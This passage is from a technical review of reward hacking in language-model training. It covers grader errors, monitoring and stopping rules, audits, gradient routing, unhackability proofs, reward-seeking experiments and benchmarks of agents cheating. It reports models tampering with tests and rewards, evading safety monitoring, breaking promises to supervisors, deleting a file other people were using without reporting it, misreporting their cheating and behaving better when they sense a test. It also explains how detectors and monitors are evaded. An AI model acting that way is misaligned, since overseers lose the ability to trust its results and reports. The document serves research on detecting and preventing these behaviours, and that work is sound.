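Some errors fall between these types. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. These errors differed for every question, and the model could not trigger them with a phrase. The model still lost 1.5 points when 10 percent of the key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was. These drops are much smaller than a collapse, but they grew steadily with the number of errors, and a correction designed for random noise did not help.

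It is unclear how the risk changes as models improve. A more capable model solves more problems honestly, so it gains less from an exploit, and GPT-5 listed labels far less often than GPT-5 nano. But a more capable model can produce a wider range of exploits. GPT-5 mini listed more labels when it had more time to reason, and OLMo did so only after longer training. Zhang's results come from small models and short programs, so they do not settle the question.

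Researchers also disagree about which errors to fix first. Some of the studies that Gupta and Joshi cover recommend making sure that accepted answers are right, even if the grader rejects more good ones. Others recommend reducing the combined rate of false positives and false negatives, which is the same as maximising $J$. For random errors, the better choice depends on how often the model already succeeds, as the earlier calculation of $J/\sigma$ shows. For errors that a model can trigger on many prompts, the case for removing false positives first is much stronger. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accepting a single word destroyed learning, while even rejecting every answer in English only delayed it.

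## Detecting exploitation and responding to it

A hacked run cannot be told from a good one by its training score, and Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record doesn't help either. Two cases can have the same grader even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same answers, scores and updates in both, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart. Detection requires outside information, such as a second measure of quality, human judgement or knowledge of the task, even something as simple as the fact that an empty answer cannot solve an equation.

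### What to monitor

**An independent evaluator** should differ from the grader in its training data or in how it works. For example, hidden tests can check a judging model, and a parser trained on annotated text can check a hand-written grammar. The evaluator catches exploits of the grader's faults unless it has the same faults.

Adding evaluators of the same kind helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. The effective number of independent judges is then

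$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write text that fooled the separate judge used for evaluation.

An evaluator gradually becomes less independent as developers use it to tune models. Suppose a developer scores ten models, each on its own 400 prompts, and every model has a true success rate of 75 percent. The best score will be about 3.3 points too high on average. Repeated selection also favours models that happen to suit the evaluator's faults, so developers need to measure the final result with an evaluator they did not use to choose models.

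In a blind human comparison, raters compare answers from the original and trained models, shown in random order, without knowing which is which. They notice awkward or irrelevant text that nobody wrote a program to measure. They can miss false statements and rare grammatical errors, and an overall preference doesn't show what changed. About 200 pairs, not counting ties, give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 60 percent. If developers keep choosing the version that raters like, they start to select for whatever pleases those raters, such as bold text. Using new raters and prompts reduces this problem.

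**Output statistics** such as length, repetition, word diversity, the share of valid outputs and the most common opening words take so little compute that they can be calculated at every step. They catch sudden collapses, such as a slide into empty answers, but miss exploits that leave the statistics looking normal, such as the extra citations that a length check would have passed. SAGA's three automatic checks are partly of this kind. Turning a statistic into a penalty teaches the model to stay just inside the limit, so the statistic is no longer useful as a warning.

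**Abilities that training did not target.** Gupta and Joshi report that training with noisy mathematics rewards lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a science test from 73.9 to 43.9 percent. Averages can hide such losses. In another study, models were rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer. They lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and gained only 0.7 percent, while average accuracy held steady or rose. Developers can detect such losses by checking results for individual problems, but only for the abilities they thought to test.

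A task with no legitimate solution tests for exploitation directly, because any pass must be an exploit. Anthropic added a security exercise of this kind to its pre-release tests after its audits failed to warn of severe misalignment in a model. Such tests lose their value if developers train on them or adjust the model until it passes.

Developers can also have a language model read the outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that had no access to the judge and still flagged all six exploited runs in one study. In another study, showing a detector ten attempts at once raised its score on artificial coding exploits from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1. For exploits that depended on the meaning of the code, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

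### Sample size and the stopping rule

Small evaluation sets cannot show small declines. If two models each answer $n$ separate prompts and succeed with probability $p$, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.75$ and $n = 400$, the standard error of the difference between the models is 3.1 points, so a drop of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this error, because only prompts on which their results differ add noise. If they differ on a share $d$ of prompts, the standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 1.6 points when $d$ is 10 percent. The table gives the number of prompts per model needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

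| True drop | Separate prompts | Same prompts, results differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,180 | 310 |
| 3 points | 3,270 | 870 |
| 2 points | 7,350 | 1,960 |

A stopping rule should specify the evaluator, the prompts, the interval between checks and the size of drop that ends the run. For example, a developer might check every 50 steps and stop if the independent score is two standard errors below its best value while the grader's score has risen. Reward hacking can also make the independent score stall instead of drop, so the rule also needs a limit on the number of checks without improvement.

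If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. The best earlier score was also probably lucky, which makes a later drop look larger than it is. The developer can confirm the drop on a second set of prompts before discarding any training. Writing down the stopping rule beforehand matters because almost any checkpoint can look like the right place to stop once the curves are visible. Changing the rule after a disappointing run has the same drawback as tuning on the evaluator.

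### A rubric experiment with weak and strong graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show what such monitoring can reveal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judging model marked as met.

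GPT-4o-mini served as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The reference panel, which never supplied a reward, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On individual criteria, the panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the grader had newly accepted since the previous check, and asked how many of these all three panel members rejected:

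$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly accepted criteria}}$$

| Grader and subject | Verdicts that were wrong acceptances, before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
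| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the two scores stayed close together. HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

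The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it probably understates the problem. But it can rise because real progress slows. If there are 39 wrong and 61 right acceptances in one interval, and 39 wrong and 21 right in a later one, the rate rises from 39 to 65 percent even though the number of wrong acceptances stays the same. Developers should track that number as well.

The graders' wrong acceptances fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, assuming something the answer did not state, and accepting a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same.

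A stronger grader did not fix faults in the rubrics. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and little penalised errors or irrelevant material. An evaluator applying the same rubric as the grader would have missed the decline in accuracy and concision.

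Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a less resource-intensive signal for when to stop, called the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probability the model assigns to those answers without the rubric. As the gap shrinks, the model's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This does not contradict the proof about training records, because the signal rests on the assumption that the model understands the rubric and can follow it. The signal cannot detect faults in the rubric, and each result comes from a single training run.

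### Stopping earlier and repairing the grader

Going back to the checkpoint with the best independent score discards only the training after that checkpoint. In the medical run with the weak grader, stopping at step 200 would have kept the whole HealthBench gain. But the model would still have had the exploits it had learned by then, and it would not have matched the result of training with the better grader.

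Repairing the grader takes more work but allows training to continue. Gupta and Joshi describe one project that cut the exploit rate of software agents from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by hardening the graders, without reducing task success. In another, researchers trained a judge to reject the strings that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented every collapse. However, a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. The comparison of shared and unique errors suggests that faults that earn rewards on many prompts should be repaired first.

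Training should then resume from a checkpoint that predates the exploit, because a model that has learned even a little exploitation can return to it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which six models learned from example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained exploits. Two of the six began exploiting the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Using the true reward to filter out the examples with exploits prevented this.

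### Rebuilding the pairs

For DPO, the problem may be in the stored pairs. If longer answers or a certain phrase usually win, collecting more pairs in the same way preserves the pattern. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the misleading feature. They take a chosen answer, change the feature, and randomly label one of the two versions as chosen.

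If $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model has no preference between the versions. The push towards zero is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with $m = 2$ has about eight times the effect of one with $m = 0.2$. Selecting the ties with the largest $|m|` therefore reduces the number needed for training. In tests on simple models and language models, this rule and another that needs more computation reduced reliance on misleading features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

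DCRM would favour a pair of responses that differ only in a rewarded phrase, but labelling the same pair at random teaches the model to ignore the phrase. This method works only if developers know which feature is misleading and can change it without affecting quality, and its mathematical guarantees cover only a simplified model.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a known share $\varepsilon$ of pairs have reversed labels, developers can correct the loss without finding the bad pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced this correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

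$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for one pair. To see why it works, let $A$ be the loss with the true order and $B$ the loss with the order reversed. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B$ when the label is right and $(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A$ when it is wrong. Weighting these by their probabilities, $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, cancels the $B$ terms and leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)A$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $A$, the loss that clean labels would have produced.

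The correction amplifies random variation. The two losses have weights of 1.33 and −0.33 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and 3 and −2 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

A pass-or-fail reward has a similar correction. The grader's average score is $\mathrm{FP} + J r^*$, so subtracting FP and dividing by $J$ recovers the true reward on average. With FP at 10 percent and FN at 15 percent, a pass becomes 1.2 and a fail becomes −0.13. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so developers have to apply it afterwards. Another version needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about 10 percent of rejected answers to a small judging model. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised one score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points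 with real graders.

All these corrections apply one error rate to every output of a given kind. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary from pair to pair, which requires an accurate model of where errors occur. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair its own weight. A label is trusted at a weight of 1, ignored at 0.5 and reversed at 0. The weight drops only when the label strongly conflicts with the trained model's own preference. The win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 percent. It was also higher than the win rate of DPO on clean labels, so part of the gain must come from something other than correcting wrong labels.

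It is hard to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues show that if the true difference in score is $d$, even the best test misjudges whether a label was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, assuming that flipped labels are as common as correct ones. That probability is 27 percent when the difference is 1 and 5 percent when it is 3. Exploits are even harder to detect because a model that has learned one agrees with the labels that reward it, so those pairs keep their full weight. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the GRPO corrections against false positives that a model can trigger.

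### Spending a small budget on trusted audits

An audit is a reliable check, by a person or a more compute-intensive program, of whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training. They estimate from the audited exploits which parameter change would make exploits more common. They remove the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate, and subtract the rest from the GRPO update. The pass rate then keeps rising as before, so fewer exploits must mean more correct answers, as long as the grader accepts every correct answer.

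To test this, they gave a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rules for replacing six digits with pairs of digits. The grader checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. The results are averages over five runs, each with 320 sampled answers.

| Training | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Audits per run |
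|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| With every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| With a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Removing the part that affects the pass rate made training faster. When every accepted answer was audited, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0 percent with this step and 65.6 percent without it, but by the end of training the version without it was slightly ahead.

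Seventy-two audits were enough partly because exploits were common. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints, and 39 percent of its answers were exploits before reinforcement learning. If only 1 percent of accepted answers were exploits, 72 random audits would have a 48 percent chance of finding none. Auditing suspicious answers more often would help, but every accepted answer would still need some chance of being audited, and the calculation would have to correct for the unequal chances. The researchers also assumed that audits were perfect and included only one kind of exploit.

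Using a trusted grader for occasional training steps is simpler but can take many more checks. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training that would have plateaued was only delayed when a perfect grader was used on every tenth step. Preventing collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

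### Confining exploits to parameters that developers can remove

Penalising every exploit a detector finds makes the detector part of the reward, and the model can then learn to exploit the combined system. Suppose one exploit is detectable and another is not, and both always pass the original grader. If 90 percent of answers already use the detectable exploit, an answer using the other scores barely above average, so training barely reinforces it. Penalising the detectable exploit, or deleting the answers that use it from training, lowers the average. The undetectable exploit can then spread even though the detector finds no exploits.

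Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), uses the detector only to decide which parameters an answer can update:

1. Freeze the original model and add two groups of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to remove later.
2. Generate answers with both groups switched on.
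3. Let an unflagged answer update both groups. Let a flagged answer update only the removable group, at double strength.
4. Also train the model with the removable group switched off, on tasks without exploits, so that the remaining neurons learn to work alone.
5. Delete the removable group after training.

The doubling keeps the total push towards flagged answers about the same. Without it, the model would learn detected exploits more slowly than undetected ones, and the detector would again act as a reward.

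The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle. The model wrote a solution and a program to test it, and earned a reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test, removing a rule from it or changing the puzzle, but the detector recognised only replaced tests. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed a rule in about 26 percent of answers. With GRAFT, it replaced the test in up to 38 percent of answers during training. After the removable group was deleted, exploits of all kinds appeared in 1.6 percent of answers, compared with 4.7 percent before training, and the share of puzzles solved in a version that allowed no cheating rose by about 16 percentage points. Updating both groups with every answer and then deleting one left exploits in about 22 percent of answers, so the low rate depended on the routing.

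Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why undetected exploits also disappeared. Once the model uses detected exploits, it may have little reward to gain from finding others. The removable group may already make all exploits likely, so that undetected ones cause only small updates outside the group. The group's existing features may also absorb most of what the model would learn from an undetected exploit. The first explanation fits the puzzle experiment, where undetected exploits never became common, but not the tests in which the model kept producing undetected exploits. The researchers describe their evidence for the other two as limited.

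The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming work. Half of the recordings contained exploits, and the detector had labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the comparison was inconclusive. Each result came from one training run, and the researchers note that ignoring an explicit instruction may be undesirable.

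In six smaller environments, models trained with GRAFT often solved fewer tasks than models trained with a penalty. If the model produces nothing but exploits during training, it has no honest answers to learn from, and some useful skills may end up in the neurons that developers delete. The method also fails when undetected exploits differ too much from detected ones. Ward and colleagues used simple detectors and chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice. In an easier version of the puzzle, where only half the prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method worked equally well. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable and drop that instruction afterwards.

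GRAFT still needs a detector that recognises some of the exploits. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without a detector by using artificial examples to prepare the removable part of the model. This suppressed about 63 percent of the exploitation, less than methods that used labelled exploits.

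## How far a fixed grader can align a model

Each of these repairs deals with particular exploits, and a model may find others. A developer can almost never build a fixed grader that no model could exploit, although the proof of this uses a very strict standard of safety.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A pass-or-fail grader accepts A and B and rejects C. It never scores a worse answer above a better one, so it looks safe. But a language model gives each answer with some probability, and its average reward depends on the whole mixture:

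| Model | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes A 80% of the time and C 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always writes B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training that moves the model from the first row to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy reward is hackable. They call a reward trivial if all policies earn the same average, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy reached by a sufficiently small change to its probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A proxy that ignores even one distinction that matters to the true reward is therefore hackable.

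The proof is simplest when policies can be mixed. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy $\pi^*$ is best under both and another, $\pi_\perp$, is worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. For any policy $\pi$, some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ has the same true reward as $\pi$, and some mixture $\pi_\beta$ has the same proxy reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, then $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, so both rewards rank policies the same way. In the example, always writing B gives $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$. The halfway mixture writes A 80 percent of the time, as in the first row of the table.

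The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It makes no assumption about how training moves from one policy to another.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when the policies are restricted to those with a nearly optimal proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic ones. Limiting the KL divergence from the reference model doesn't avoid the result either, because the policies within that limit still include an open set.

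Restricting the choice to a finite number of policies helps. If the model in the example must always give the same answer, only three policies remain, and the grader never ranks any two of them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the policies' average visits to each situation and action do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

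A developer who picks one of five saved checkpoints is choosing from a finite set, so the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists. But the developer's parser or test suite may not be one.

Training a language model falls between these two cases. The model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the policies it can reach form an infinite set that contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of such sets, one where a simplified reward is safe and one where the same simplification fails. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a particular network can exploit a particular grader.

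Even when a proxy is hackable, training may never exploit it, because the definition also covers policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* makes the same criticism. In earlier experiments, Pan and colleagues optimised deliberately imperfect rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

The theorem implies that a reward for one narrow task is always hackable if the true reward includes everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then validating the policy before deployment.

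### The over-optimisation curve

The theorem does not specify how much optimisation is too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this for learned reward models. A "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judges and supplied the labels for training a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxy and tracked the gold-standard score as the models moved away from their starting point.

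For reinforcement learning, that score followed the same curve that later fitted DPO, rising and then falling as the model drifted. Whatever the constants in its formula, the shape around the peak is the same:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Four times | 61% |
| About 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping optimisation somewhat early sacrifices little performance. Larger language models started with higher scores and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model without measurably improving the gold-standard score.

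Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and similar methods, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting the objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The curve is a less reliable guide when the grader is a program. With the logic checker that accepted lists of labels, the true reward levelled off instead of falling. When a grader accepted any answer containing "python", the true reward fell almost to zero, but weak programming tests did hardly any harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that may explain why the limit is hard to foresee. The accuracy a model can reach depends on how many right answers the grader accepts when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong ones, and small-scale measurements cannot predict this.

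### What a grader leaves out

A grader can also be accurate and still miss most of what matters. "The Moon is larger than the Earth" is a grammatical sentence, so a parser is right to accept it. Parsers don't measure truth, usefulness or harm, so SAGA's Icelandic model could improve its parse score while getting worse at answering questions. Gupta and Joshi point out that in mathematics, a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning is an error only if the designer cares about the reasoning.

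Formal proof is the strongest case for automatic grading. The core of the proof-checking language Lean verifies every step, and persuasive style or stock phrases don't affect it. Gupta and Joshi discuss a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

That argument covers the proof but not the statement being proved. Someone has to translate the intended problem into formal language, and the translation can go wrong in two ways. The first is that it can make the problem too easy. Suppose a theorem is about all numbers $n$ with certain properties, and a typo requires $n$ to be both above 5 and below 3. No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and a model can prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

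Translating a true statement into Lean can also make it false. For integers, $a - b + b = a$ always holds. But in Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so $3 - 5 + 5$ equals 5. A model that fails to prove the formal version gets no reward, although the intended statement is trivial.

These mistakes are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some were vacuous statements or loopholes in the testing software, which inflate scores, and others were unprovable statements, which lower them. A separate system translated informal answers into formal statements and proved them, but only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right. Since a proof checker guarantees that the proofs are valid, most of the errors probably came from the translation.

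Formal proof still makes human checking much easier, because a mathematician can read a short statement instead of a long proof. But this only works for properties that someone can state precisely. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or harmless answer, so a grader for those qualities has to measure something else.

### Whether learned gaming spreads

A model that exploits a grader may have learned one trick, or it may have learned to pursue whatever earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

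Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. The companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that a model may learn to skip every difficult software test without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward. Training scores can't distinguish such a model from one that follows its developers' intentions, because both get the same reward whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

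The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
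3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A single copy of the model would not be enough, because it might use more list comprehensions only because the documents mention them often, or because it infers that users like them too. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may not believe it or may recognise that they are being tested.

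The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The average grader gap across 14 sets of coding tasks tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 runs per condition.

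| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was breaking its promise at nearly the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it behave honestly, which suggests that its honesty depended on the expected reward. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

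Training a model to exploit tests also increased reward-seeking. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average grader gap was 33 points in the ordinary version and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. A Kimi K2.5 model trained to cheat changed much less, and Redwood had already judged that it had learned the cheating less fully.

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader have a causal effect, which is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning. But the o3 checkpoints were never released as products, the upward trend varied between tasks, and the comparison of cheating and ordinary models covers only two model families.

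For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It was willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at a task. However, the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Because they deliberately selected exploitable environments, the study shows what heavy exposure can cause but doesn't establish what ordinary training usually does.

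All of this evidence comes from large-scale reinforcement learning or from models trained specifically to cheat, not from DPO on pairs built by a parser. Little about training a 1.3-billion-parameter model to continue short Icelandic sentences would lead it to form beliefs about graders, and the training offers no chance to tamper with one. The o3 results therefore don't show that SAGA makes a model dishonest. They matter more for developers who use test suites or other checks to train capable agents over many steps.

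### Cheating in current models

Released models still cheat, at very different rates. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

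Gray Swan ran this test on 20 models, eight of which are in the table. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
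| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, a small difference, such as that between 0.8 and 1.1 percent, means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The rates also depend on the test. Gray Swan gave Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same score, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent.

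A low score may also reflect a model's awareness of being tested. peralice added a line to the prompt of an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, dropped only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

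Other evidence makes the finding plausible. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic reported little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so it's hard to tell how much to adjust the audit's results.

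Asking a model whether it cheated is not a dependable alternative. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Every model AISI had tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, from 475 cybersecurity runs each.

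Cheating can spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Some agents saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and others saw an empty record. On a new problem with no shared record, 70 percent of the first group cheated, compared with 32 percent of the second. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". These agents learned from text they were shown, so the result doesn't show that training on a faulty grader has the same effect. But a grader that catches a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

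### The case for fixed graders

Automatic grading has nevertheless produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where the check often covers most of what the user wants. A correct solution to an equation is useful whether the model was pursuing the solution or the reward.

The check doesn't have to be perfect, either. There is evidence that models tolerate random noise, and Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that a mathematics grader had rejected, of which 38.5 percent were correct. Repairing these false rejections raised the trained model's score only from 51.8 to 54.5, so the original grader had supported most of the learning despite its errors.

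Human and model graders are proxies too. People overlook mistakes and favour attractive formatting. About 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong. Models that grade such steps are flawed too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43 percent of the reward a model had gained from this kind of grader disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the apparent progress came from wording.

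The unhackability theorem applies equally to human raters and judging models. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from people are "almost certainly hackable". Replacing a parser with either kind of grader therefore exchanges one set of faults for another. This is worthwhile when the new grader measures something important that the parser misses, such as whether a sentence is true, or when its faults are harder to exploit.
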